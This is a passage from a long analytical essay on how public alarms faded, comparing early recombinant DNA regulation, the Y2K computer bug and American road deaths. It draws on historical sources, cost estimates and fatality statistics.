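| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still binding on institutions with NIH funding |

The first big relaxation came before the polyoma results were published, so they cannot have been the main reason for it. Its scientific basis was the conclusion of experts at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. By that October Berg had also changed his mind about the risks, citing three years of experience and the agreement of infectious disease experts. The polyoma tests came in time to inform the later, larger exemptions. Talbot, an NIH official, says only that risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the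 changes.

The rules outlasted the fear. In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making them voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 instead for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but disagreed so much about the details that none reached the floor of either house. Meanwhile, bacteria had begun to produce human insulin and growth hormone, and in March 1980 Newsweek ran the headline "DNA's new miracles". The prospect of new drugs and profits probably made the public, and perhaps the regulators, more willing to accept reassurance. Still, evidence did more to calm this alarm than it did to calm the one about mobile phones. Scientists had asked for tests in the same letter that raised the alarm, NIH paid for them,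 and the experiments that looked riskiest stayed under tight control while the testing went on.

### Whether the caution was worthwhile

By 1983, according to Talbot, researchers in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. That record alone doesn't show whether the clones were harmless or containment had worked. The 1981 exemption provides a better test, because researchers could then use ordinary K-12 without the sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that the guidelines had once required. The feared outbreaks still did not occur, so the hazard was probably never there, at least for this strain. This is much weaker evidence about toxin genes and dangerous pathogens, which remained under stricter control.

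*Promise and challenge of genetics*, a 1981 Christian Science Monitor report on a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, similarly concluded that the early concerns had been largely ill-founded, but that this did not mean the techniques were "totally without risk".

Berg and Watson both came to think that they had overestimated the danger, but Watson regretted signing the 1974 letter and campaigned against the rules, while Berg continued to defend the caution. Watson had himself favored caution two years before Asilomar, when he rejected a colleague's suggestion at a meeting on laboratory hazards that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. In the National Library of Medicine's paraphrase, Berg thought that the technology's eventual success might owe much to scientists' early willingness to err on the safe side. The moratorium slowed research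 briefly, but a common set of rules then helped it move forward and eased public concern.

They disagree about how to judge a decision made under uncertainty. Suppose that precautions impose a burden C, and that without them an accident has probability p and would do damage D. If the precautions would prevent the accident, they are worth taking when pD is greater than C. In 1974 nobody could estimate p with any confidence, and D might have included an epidemic of cancer, while the pause delayed one part of biology by some months. As evidence lowered estimates of p, the same reasoning that had supported strict rules began to support relaxing them. Its weakness is that a large enough imagined D can justify almost any delay. The reasoning is much more persuasive when someone is also trying to find out what p is, as NIH was.

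Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as NIH director, argues that a fair verdict on Asilomar must ignore both the absence of any later disaster and the benefits that the research brought. This seems right for judging whether the scientists acted sensibly on what they knew, but they could have made better use of that knowledge. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had also considered whether K-12 could become dangerous, but by Fredrickson's account the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the calculations. Experts did not reach a settled view until Falmouth, more than two years later. Caution was reasonable in 1974, but some of the strictest rules of 1976 might have been unnecessary if the Falmouth review had come first.

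Optimists can fairly cite recombinant DNA as a case of alarm about something largely harmless. But people could not safely have ignored the alarm, because in 1974 the scientists best placed to judge did not yet know this. They found out partly because they took the alarm seriously enough to investigate.

### What the rules left out

The guidelines dealt with accidents in laboratories. They bound only institutions with federal funding, though private companies followed them by choice. They also did not address whether people should redesign living things at all. In 1980, after the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, the leaders of national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies complained that no government agency was addressing the "fundamental ethical questions" (Office of Technology Assessment, 1981). A presidential commission replied that oversight of the biological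 hazards was adequate, but agreed to study the ethical and social issues.

Deliberate misuse was another gap. In June 1982, Johnson reports, NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the international convention of 1972 already covered such work. The convention did cover it in law, but had no inspectors to enforce it. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, yet it was secretly running a large biological weapons programme. Defectors later revealed that the programme had used genetic engineering to alter pathogens. Tests of whether weakened bacteria could infect mice by accident were irrelevant to that danger. Biological weapons were on the agenda when scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting.

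## The year 2000 computer problem

Nobody knew in 1974 whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but the year 2000 computer problem, also known as Y2K or the Millennium Bug, was certainly a real fault. Anyone could reproduce it by setting a computer's clock forward. People were unsure how much damage it would do. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, 1 January 2000 passed quietly, and people have argued ever since about how much of that was due to the repairs.

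### Two-digit years

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s usually stored a year as two digits, so that 1970 became 70, because storage was expensive and much of the data was on punched cards with only 80 columns. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), the software engineer Martyn Thomas calls this a sensible decision at the time. Programmers kept doing it partly so that old and new programs could share data, but mainly because they did not expect their work to last until 2000.

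Many programs calculate a length of time by subtracting one year from another. Bowen (2015) gives age as an example. For someone born in 1970, a program running in 1995 would correctly calculate 95 − 70 = 25. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 70 = −70, and would either stop with an error or continue with an age of −70.

Interest calculations go wrong in the same way. Suppose a bank lends £1,000 in 1995 at 5% simple interest. By 2000 the borrower owes £1,000 × 0.05 × 5 = £250 in interest. A program using two-digit years would calculate that 00 − 95 = −95 years had passed and put the interest at −£4,750, as if the bank owed the borrower money. If the program ignored the minus sign, it would charge £4,750. In January 2000 some people did receive bills for interest since 1900, and at least one person briefly became rich.

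Programs also put dates in the wrong order, because 99 is greater than 00. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its system treated that as the latest bulletin.

Isolated errors of this kind had happened before. In 1992 a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her record gave her year of birth as 88. People were alarmed that so many systems might fail at once. Newspapers warned of power cuts, failed water supplies and lost bank records. Embedded systems, the small computers built into equipment such as lifts and oil platforms, were a particular worry because they were hard to find and repair.

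### The repairs and their cost

Correcting a single date was easy, but a large bank might have more than 50,000 programs. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" did much to publicise the problem, explained in an oral history published by Columbia Engineering that if one program switched to four-digit years, every program that exchanged data with it had to change too.

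Some organisations expanded the year in every date to four digits. Others used a cheaper method called windowing, which left the data alone and changed how the program interpreted it. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the fault until the end of the window. Many organisations bought new systems instead. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve their accounts unless essential systems were certified for 2000, which got the attention of company boards.

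Nobody knows exactly what all this cost. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says it is "not well evidenced", and *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer from early 2000, starts the range at $200 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending at $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Governments could count their own spending, but the national totals depend on estimates for thousands of private firms. It is also unclear how much of a new computer's price to count if the owner would soon have replaced the old one anyway. But individual bills were large. The Inter-American Development Bank, with fewer than 2,500 people, spent $17 million, or at least $6,800 per employee.

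### What failed anyway

The alarm faded within weeks. Organisations reported hundreds of faults in January 2000, but the Senate committee found that none had caused serious disruption, and it disbanded at the end of February. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that managers of Y2K programmes at a conference that January classed 80% of failures as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions and 4% as significant interruptions.

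Some of the trouble came from the repairs. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reports that a faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours.

A failure with much worse consequences went unrecognised for months. A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a computer program to estimate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 the program miscalculated the mother's age, which is the main factor in the estimate. The laboratory served nine hospitals, and it told about 150 high-risk women that they were at low risk. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) describes a woman whose estimated risk rose from 1 in 570 to 1 in 150 when the laboratory recalculated it.

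Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which draws on the official inquiry, counts 158 women, of whom two had babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, a report on the same inquiry in The Independent, gives four births and two abortions.

The laboratory had tested the program for Y2K faults and believed it was safe. In mid-January a nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back and called several times, but the person who had done the testing assured a colleague that everything was fine. The fault continued until late May. Once the program's maintainer looked for it, finding and correcting it took 37 minutes.

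### Quiggin's comparison

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) treats the year 2000 as a natural experiment, comparing groups that happened to act differently without a researcher arranging it. The United States, Britain and Australia made large, systematic efforts to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Many small firms and schools in the English-speaking countries had also done little.

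Places that skipped the repairs had no disaster, which suggests that the repairs did not prevent one elsewhere. Italy had no significant trouble, and the small firms and schools reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted.

Quiggin accepts that repairs prevented some minor problems, so he is not calling Y2K a hoax. He also accepts that an organisation should check in advance any system that has to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means correcting faults after they appear, as people do with most software.

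Quiggin also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then, so their programs were already handling the new dates. Pew Charitable Trusts' *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999) found one reported glitch among the 46 American states that started a new financial year that July. It occurred in Nebraska, where technicians upgrading a database accidentally erased about 2,500 arrest warrants. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000.

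That estimate is too confident. Gartner's 35% was a forecast, and many of the systems that got through 1999 had already been repaired. The comparison between countries is better evidence, because it includes some that had repaired much less.

### How well the replies hold up

According to the Co-Intelligence Institute, John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said the countries that lagged behind depended less on digital technology. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy.

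Lower dependence on computers cannot fully explain Italy's quiet New Year, because Italy also spent less relative to the equipment it had. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations set up, divided each country's estimated spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a crude measure of how much digital equipment it had. The result was about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The real gap between the United States and Italy was probably wider, because Americans had started years earlier. Their total spending of $100 billion comes to about $580 per line, roughly six times Italy's figure if Italy did nearly all its work in 1999. But Italy still spent an estimated $2.5 billion that year, so its experience does not show what would have happened without any preparation.

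Another reply is that late starters benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The Conversation argues this, noting that suppliers distributed software patches worldwide. Umpleby adds that multinational companies seem to have been working with Italian utilities and other key businesses without telling the Italian government. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking, the utilities told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby heard this account from people who had worked on Y2K and does not cite records from the utilities or their suppliers, which could confirm it.

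Quiggin responds that if other countries could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia should have done the same. That is a fair criticism of Australia, and it weakens the official case for having every organisation inspect every device. But it doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary, because somebody had to write the patches. Suppliers can also patch only the products they sell, so they could not have repaired a program that a bank or hospital had written for itself. Custom software in unprepared organisations would therefore be a much better test of Quiggin's argument than ordinary office computers. The Sheffield program was custom software, and it failed badly, although one case can't show how common such failures would have been.

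There is good evidence that late starters could also learn from early ones. In 1996 repairs to business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Thomas reports that automated tools instead cut it to a few pennies. Engineers also learned which equipment they could safely ignore. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the forecast to 0.001%. As with the NIH rules on recombinant DNA, testing showed that much of the early caution was unnecessary, but this time the results came too late to save much money. The results explain how Italy could prepare cheaply, but they also support Quiggin's view that most checks of embedded chips found nothing.

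Finally, defenders of the repairs say that many failures never became public. This claim can be partly checked, and it is mostly true. Before the New Year, over 70% of companies in American surveys said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international centre even though reliable news services had reported some there. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, testimony from the US Congress's audit office, Willemssen (2000) warns that information from abroad was especially limited because countries reported on themselves and concentrated on faults that reduced services.

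Quiggin argues, with some justice, that this reply supports the opposite conclusion. If thousands of firms corrected their faults before customers noticed, fix on failure worked for them. But it only works when someone notices the fault. The Sheffield program kept producing plausible numbers, so the repair came almost five months late, though it took 37 minutes.

Quiggin is therefore probably right about most small firms, office equipment and embedded chips. The case for repairing large custom systems in advance is much stronger. Quiggin's comparison provides little evidence about them, because even in Italy the most important systems received some attention.

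### The preparedness paradox

Supporters of the repairs often appeal to the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a real danger look imaginary. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. The paradox is a good answer to those people, because successful repairs would have led to a quiet New Year even if the danger was serious.

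A quiet New Year in an unprepared country is stronger evidence that the danger was trivial than one in a well-prepared country. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the danger was serious or trivial. In a well-prepared country, a quiet New Year was very likely either way, so the odds should stay at about one to one. In an unprepared country, a serious danger would probably have caused visible trouble. If the chance of a quiet New Year there was only one in five with a serious danger, but close to certain with a trivial one, then a quiet New Year moves the odds to five to one in favour of a trivial danger. The replies to Quiggin give reasons to raise the one in five. If patches and borrowed knowledge made it four in five, the odds move only to 1.25 to one. These probabilities are invented, but much of the dispute about Italy is about what the real ones were.

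The paradox cannot show that a precaution was needed, because anyone who backed a useless precaution can invoke it too. Suppose a village pays a man to ring a bell every night to keep wolves away. When no wolves come, he can say the bell worked, even if there are no wolves in the country.

Quiggin argues that this made the incentives around Y2K one-sided. Managers who recommended full repairs could credit them for a quiet New Year, while those who recommended waiting would get little thanks for the money saved and would risk blame or a lawsuit if anything failed. These incentives also make companies' spending weak evidence of how large the danger was. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes the congressman Stephen Horn as saying in January 2000 that company boards would never have allowed firms to squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Boards do watch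 costs, but these boards also had to satisfy auditors and worry about being sued.

People on both sides had reputations to protect. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K services internationally, and Quiggin had predicted in print in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. Looking back 25 years later, Quiggin remarks in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Tests on unrepaired systems

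The most direct way to tell whether repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was imaginary is to leave some systems unrepaired and see what happens. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* mentions an American state that left three of its computers unrepaired, and all three shut down when they reached 1 January 2000. This shows that some machines needed repair, but three is far too small a sample to estimate how many did or how much their failures would have mattered.

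Organisations could also set a system's clock forward before repairing it. Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system locked so that no one could get in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in mid-1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. These tests show that important equipment could fail, although shutting down is the safe response for a reactor. But a test in which nothing happened would rarely have made the news.

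The food company Kraft did report how many devices had passed. It tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates in some way. About three of those 83, or 4%, had date problems. Kraft regarded all 832 as critical, because a fault could leave food undercooked.

Figures like these let us compare advance checking with fix on failure, using the same test as for the recombinant DNA precautions. Checking a device is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss the fault would cause before someone fixed it. The cost of the fix doesn't matter if it is the same either way. At Kraft, the chance of a fault was about 3 in 832, so a check was worthwhile if a failure would have cost more than about 280 times as much as the check. A failure in a controller that cooks food may well have cost that much, but a failure in an office microwave oven, which some organisations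 also checked, clearly would not have.

To judge the whole repair effort, researchers would have needed to take a random sample of systems and record how many failed when the clock was moved forward, how badly they failed, how soon anyone would have noticed, and what a later repair would have cost. Governments did not collect this information. Quiggin found that Australia's official account of a programme that cost an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits.

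Many older systems based on the Unix operating system have a similar fault. They store the time as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and in January 2038 that count will become too large for the space that holds it. Engineers have already begun replacing these systems. If they first test a random sample with the clocks set forward, and publish the results for the machines that keep working as well as those that fail, it will be much easier to tell whether a quiet 2038 was due to the replacements or would have happened anyway.

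## Motor cars and road deaths

The harm from cars is well documented, whereas nobody knows how much damage the Millennium Bug would have done if programmers had left it alone. About four million people have died on American roads since 1900, so the alarm about cars cannot have faded because they were harmless. The remaining explanations are adaptation, habituation and attention shift, and the death figures help to distinguish between them.

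### The alarm of the 1920s

In 1920 Bessie Buckley, a Milwaukee schoolteacher worried about children, wrote to her local newspaper asking, "Are streets for commercial and pleasure traffic alone?" The historian Peter Norton explains in *Street Rivals* (2007) that most city people then saw the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Pedestrians crossed where they liked, vendors sold from pushcarts, and children played in the road.

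Cars did not fit into this arrangement, because people bought them to go faster than a horse. Norton estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. According to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode featuring Norton, half of those pedestrians were under 16.

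Newspapers usually blamed the driver, and juries tended to side with pedestrians. According to a University of Virginia article, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch wrote in 1923 that a plea of unavoidable accident was "the perjury of a murderer", even when a child had darted into traffic. Cities held safety weeks with parade floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children.

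Most people thought the answer was to slow cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour. The police could hardly enforce such limits, so some people called for governors, devices that stop a car from exceeding a set speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour.

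The local motor trade organised against the proposal. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that supporters bought quarter-page advertisements while opponents bought full pages. Opponents warned that the law would build "a wall around the city", because visitors' cars would need governors as well. That November, voters rejected the proposal by about seven to one.

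People in Cincinnati may still have worried about the deaths, since a voter could want safer streets and still dislike a rule that kept out most visiting cars. Governors also had support after the defeat. In a survey of police chiefs that the magazine American City published in 1926, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them. However, the seven-to-one margin was probably too wide to be explained by advertising alone.

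### How motorists won the street

Norton argues that the Cincinnati campaign frightened the motor industry into changing how people thought about streets. As long as people believed the street belonged to everyone, they felt that fast cars did not belong there and held drivers responsible for the consequences. The industry wanted people to see the street as a place for vehicles, where pedestrians had to look after themselves.

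Ridicule worked better than fines. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and the first "jaywalkers" were people who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motoring groups applied the word to anyone who crossed the road away from a crossing. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. In San Francisco, safety campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms in front of a crowd, and at a New York parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown. Some people responded by calling motorists "jay drivers", but the term never caught on.

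The industry also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, began supplying newspapers with blank accident forms. It collected the completed forms, decided who was to blame and sent its statistics back to the papers. George Graham, who had proposed the scheme, announced before any forms came back that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November a New York traffic magistrate, Bruce Cobb, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame 70% to 90% of accidents on jaywalking. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 uses of the word in 1924, compared with 119 articles containing it in all the years up to 1922.

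In January 1925 Los Angeles introduced a traffic code that confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders, who hurried back to the kerb while bystanders laughed. Other cities copied the code. Norton writes that by 1930 most people agreed that pedestrians who obstructed vehicles were jaywalkers.

Norton shows convincingly that the industry tried to shift the blame and that the blame shifted, but it is harder to show how much of the change the industry caused. Norton concedes that the pro-car coverage in the Los Angeles Times may have reflected what its readers already thought. Many more people were also becoming drivers. The country had about one motor vehicle for every 12 people in 1920 and one for every five in 1930, and new car owners had their own reasons to see the street as a driver does.

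### Three ways of counting the deaths

The table's death counts and estimates of miles driven come from *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026), by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The death rates per person up to 1972 are FHWA's death counts divided by census estimates of the population. The 2024 rate per person comes from *Quick Facts 2024*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

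| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 11.4 | 25.5 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 29.4 | 14.0 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 19.8 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 25.9 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 26.5 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 11.5 | 1.2 |

Between 1920 and 2024, total deaths more than tripled, deaths per person hardly changed, and deaths per mile fell by 95%. These figures are consistent because:

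deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

Americans drove about 450 miles per person in 1920 and about 9,700 in 2024, roughly 22 times as far. The risk of death per mile fell to about one twenty-first of its 1920 level, so road deaths per person were almost the same in both years.

The size of the decline depends on the starting year. Since 1937, when deaths per person peaked, the risk per person has fallen by about 60%. The early mileage figures are also rough. For 1923, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while FHWA gives 21.02. The council counts somewhat more deaths than FHWA in most years, and it puts the 1937 peak at 30.8 per 100,000 people. None of this changes the overall pattern. Deaths have been falling recently, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*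 puts the 2025 total at 36,640, 6.7% fewer than in 2024.

Deaths per mile is the right figure for someone deciding whether a particular journey is safe. But the figure falls if driving increases faster than deaths, even when people are driving more only because the shops have moved out of town. Deaths per person is a better guide to how likely someone is to die on the road, whether or not they drive.

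The alarm faded between 1923, the year of the Cincinnati vote, and 1930. In that time total deaths rose by 75% and deaths per person by nearly 60%, while deaths per mile fell by 28%. Most people's chance of dying on the road was rising quickly as the alarm faded, and it kept rising for several more years. Improving safety does not easily explain why people calmed down. Only deaths per mile fell, and that figure had been falling since 1909, throughout the years when the alarm was growing.

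These totals do not separate out pedestrians, who were the main concern in the 1920s. Pedestrians now make up less than a fifth of American road deaths, and few of them are children. Part of the feared harm shrank, largely because children stopped playing in the street. This was a form of adaptation, but the children in danger had to make the change, and they lost a place to play. If deaths among children had already fallen by 1930, the fading of the alarm would look more reasonable than the totals suggest.

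Concern about cars in cities also moved from accidents to congestion, according to a review of Norton's later book in the journal *Isis* (2009). Here the new worry was about the same technology, and it favoured the car because the usual remedy for congestion was to help traffic move faster.

### The second alarm

Deaths per mile fell by two-thirds between 1930 and 1961, before the federal government had any general power to set safety standards for new cars. Better roads, traffic signals, driver licensing and improved brakes probably all helped. The decline is good evidence for Thierer's view that people learn to cope with a new technology without much regulation.

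Between 1961 and 1966, however, deaths rose by 40%, and deaths per mile rose too, partly because the large generation born after the Second World War was starting to drive. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of neglecting safety in favour of style and profit. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed two laws that September. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to set safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act required states to run road safety programmes.

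The new standards first took effect in January 1968. They relied on the idea, which earlier campaigns had mostly ignored, that a crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and a moment later the people inside hit the car. Engineers could make the second collision less deadly even if drivers never improved. They fitted padded dashboards, steering columns that collapsed instead of spearing the driver, and door locks that held in a crash so that fewer people were thrown out.

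Seat belts needed laws as well as engineering, because many Americans did not wear them until states made it compulsory in the mid-1980s. Campaigners such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, pressed for tougher drink-driving laws, and the share of road deaths involving a driver impaired by alcohol fell from over 40% in 1984 to 31% in 2012. Road builders added guardrails and completed the Interstate highways, which keep opposing traffic apart.

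Much of this adaptation happened about 40 years after the first alarm had faded, and it took a second alarm to prompt it. In the 1930s, an optimist could have listed the alarm about motor cars among those that had faded, although road deaths per person were then close to their all-time peak.

### How many lives safer cars saved

According to the best-known estimate, NHTSA's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This is an attempt to measure the counterfactual harm, H₀, which nobody could do for Y2K.

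NHTSA had already estimated how well each technology worked, typically by comparing deaths in vehicles built just before and just after the manufacturer introduced it. Kahane started with recorded deaths and removed the estimated effect of one technology at a time. If a technology prevents a fraction e of deaths, and N people died in vehicles that had it, then N/(1 − e) people would have died without it.

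Kahane's example starts with 381 drivers who died in head-on crashes despite having air bags, seat belts and collapsible steering columns. Air bags reduce such deaths by 25.3%, so without them 381/0.747 = 510 drivers would have died. Seat belts reduce deaths by 42%, so removing those as well gives 510/0.58 = 879. The steering columns reduce deaths by 12.1%, and removing them brings the total to 1,000. Together, the three technologies saved 619 of these 1,000 drivers.

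In 2012, 21,696 people died in cars and light trucks. Kahane estimates that 49,214 would have died if the vehicles had been built without any of the safety technologies and nobody had worn a belt, so the technologies prevented 56% of the deaths. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved. The number saved each year more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, when state laws led millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

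Safer vehicles explain only about half of the improvement. Between 1960 and 2012, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81%, to 0.19 of its original level. Vehicle technology multiplied the rate by 0.44, and everything else multiplied it by 0.43 (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19). The other causes include better roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws, but also changes that weren't meant to improve safety, such as a shrinking share of young drivers. These other causes mattered most at first. In 1975, many cars on the road predated the 1968 standards, and vehicle technology had cut the risk by less than 10%. The sharp fall in deaths after 1973 probably owed more to the oil crisis and the national 55 mph speed limit.

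Kahane's total may overstate what the 1966 law achieved. NHTSA was assessing standards it had largely written itself. The total also includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before a standard required it, or without any requirement, and they would surely have fitted some of the rest eventually without the law. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers take more risks when they feel better protected, which would cancel some of the benefit and shift some of the danger to pedestrians. Drivers would have to become very reckless to cancel a 56% reduction, but even a modest change in how they drive would lower the total.

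Nearly all of the 613,501 people saved were inside the vehicles. Only 2,935, less than half of 1%, were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The adaptation Kahane measured was large, but it prevented few deaths of the kind that had caused the original alarm.

### Whether people got used to the deaths

The timing of the first alarm's decline suggests that people got used to the harm. *Motonormativity*, by Walker, Tapp and Davis, uses a survey to look for signs of this today. The title refers to a shared and largely unconscious assumption that people will travel mainly by car, which leads people to excuse harms from driving that they would condemn elsewhere.

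In October 2016 the polling company YouGov asked 2,157 UK adults whether they agreed with five statements. A randomly chosen half saw statements about driving, and the others saw the same statements with a few words changed. For example, 75% agreed that people should not smoke in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17% agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes. Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the experiment with 403 people in the United States. The table compares three of the pairs. The British figures for theft and risk come from *Motonormativity*, a page on the cycling site HedgehogCycling.

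| View | UK, driving version | UK, other version | US, driving version | US, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People should not drive (or smoke) where others must breathe the fumes | 17% | 75% | 20% | 94% |
| Risk is a natural part of driving (or working) | 61% | 31% | 75% | 34% |
| The police should act if someone steals a car (or belongings) left in the street | 87% | 37% | 95% | 54% |

The US theft figures show how many people disagreed with a statement that the loss was the owner's fault and that the police should not have to act.

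Walker and colleagues go too far when they call it objectively nonsensical to judge toxic fumes differently depending on their source, because their paired questions differ in more than the presence of a car. Many owners have nowhere to keep a car except the street, while hardly anyone needs to leave a bag there. Smoking in a crowd mainly benefits the smoker, but vehicles bring food to the shops and take people to work. A person could answer differently for these reasons without applying a double standard. The questions about whether a delivery driver or a chef may bend safety rules to help a business compare more similar activities, and UK respondents' answers to the two did not clearly differ.

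The researchers also point out that non-drivers mostly gave the same answers as drivers, which suggests that the answers reflect more than drivers' self-interest. But non-drivers benefit from driving too, through deliveries, buses and lifts from friends, and they were noticeably more willing than drivers to say that people should not drive in crowded areas.

None of the five pairs was directly about road deaths, but a later study included one that was. In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) asked 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the UK and the United States to rate both versions of each statement on a seven-point scale. The difference over fumes was still large, at 2.15 points. But agreement that nothing can be done to stop deaths was 0.43 points lower for traffic than for disease. If people had simply resigned themselves to road deaths, we would expect the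 opposite.

The same study found that people underestimate how many others share their views. In the United States, 66% thought they supported travel without a car more strongly than other people in their area did, and only 8% thought they supported it less. Some people may therefore keep quiet about the harm from cars because they wrongly believe their neighbours don't mind it. Complaints would then be rare, which would look like habituation even though these people had not got used to the harm.

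The psychologist Paul Slovic offers a more general reason why worry about cars might fade. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. In a 1987 article in Science, Slovic reported that two factors explained most of the differences in the ratings. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly imposed. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to cause harm. People worried most about the hazards they dreaded and wanted those regulated most strictly. Nuclear power scored high on both factors. Car crashes are familiar, usually kill one or two people at a time, and happen to drivers who feel in control.

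This fits the history of the car, which was new and alarming in 1920 and ordinary by 1930. But Slovic compared different hazards at one time and did not follow a single hazard as it became familiar. His results also show that people still knew cars were dangerous, even if they were no longer alarmed by them. When members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put motor vehicles second, after nuclear power.

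### Acceptance or habituation

Perhaps people know about road deaths and accept them because cars are worth it. The engineer Chauncey Starr made a general argument of this kind in 1969. He assumed that society finds a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so the risks people live with show how much they value what they get in return. The Cincinnati vote is some of the best evidence for this view of cars, although the children most at risk could not vote. In 1923 people had not had long to get used to the deaths, and newspapers were full of them, yet voters chose fast cars over slow ones by seven to one.

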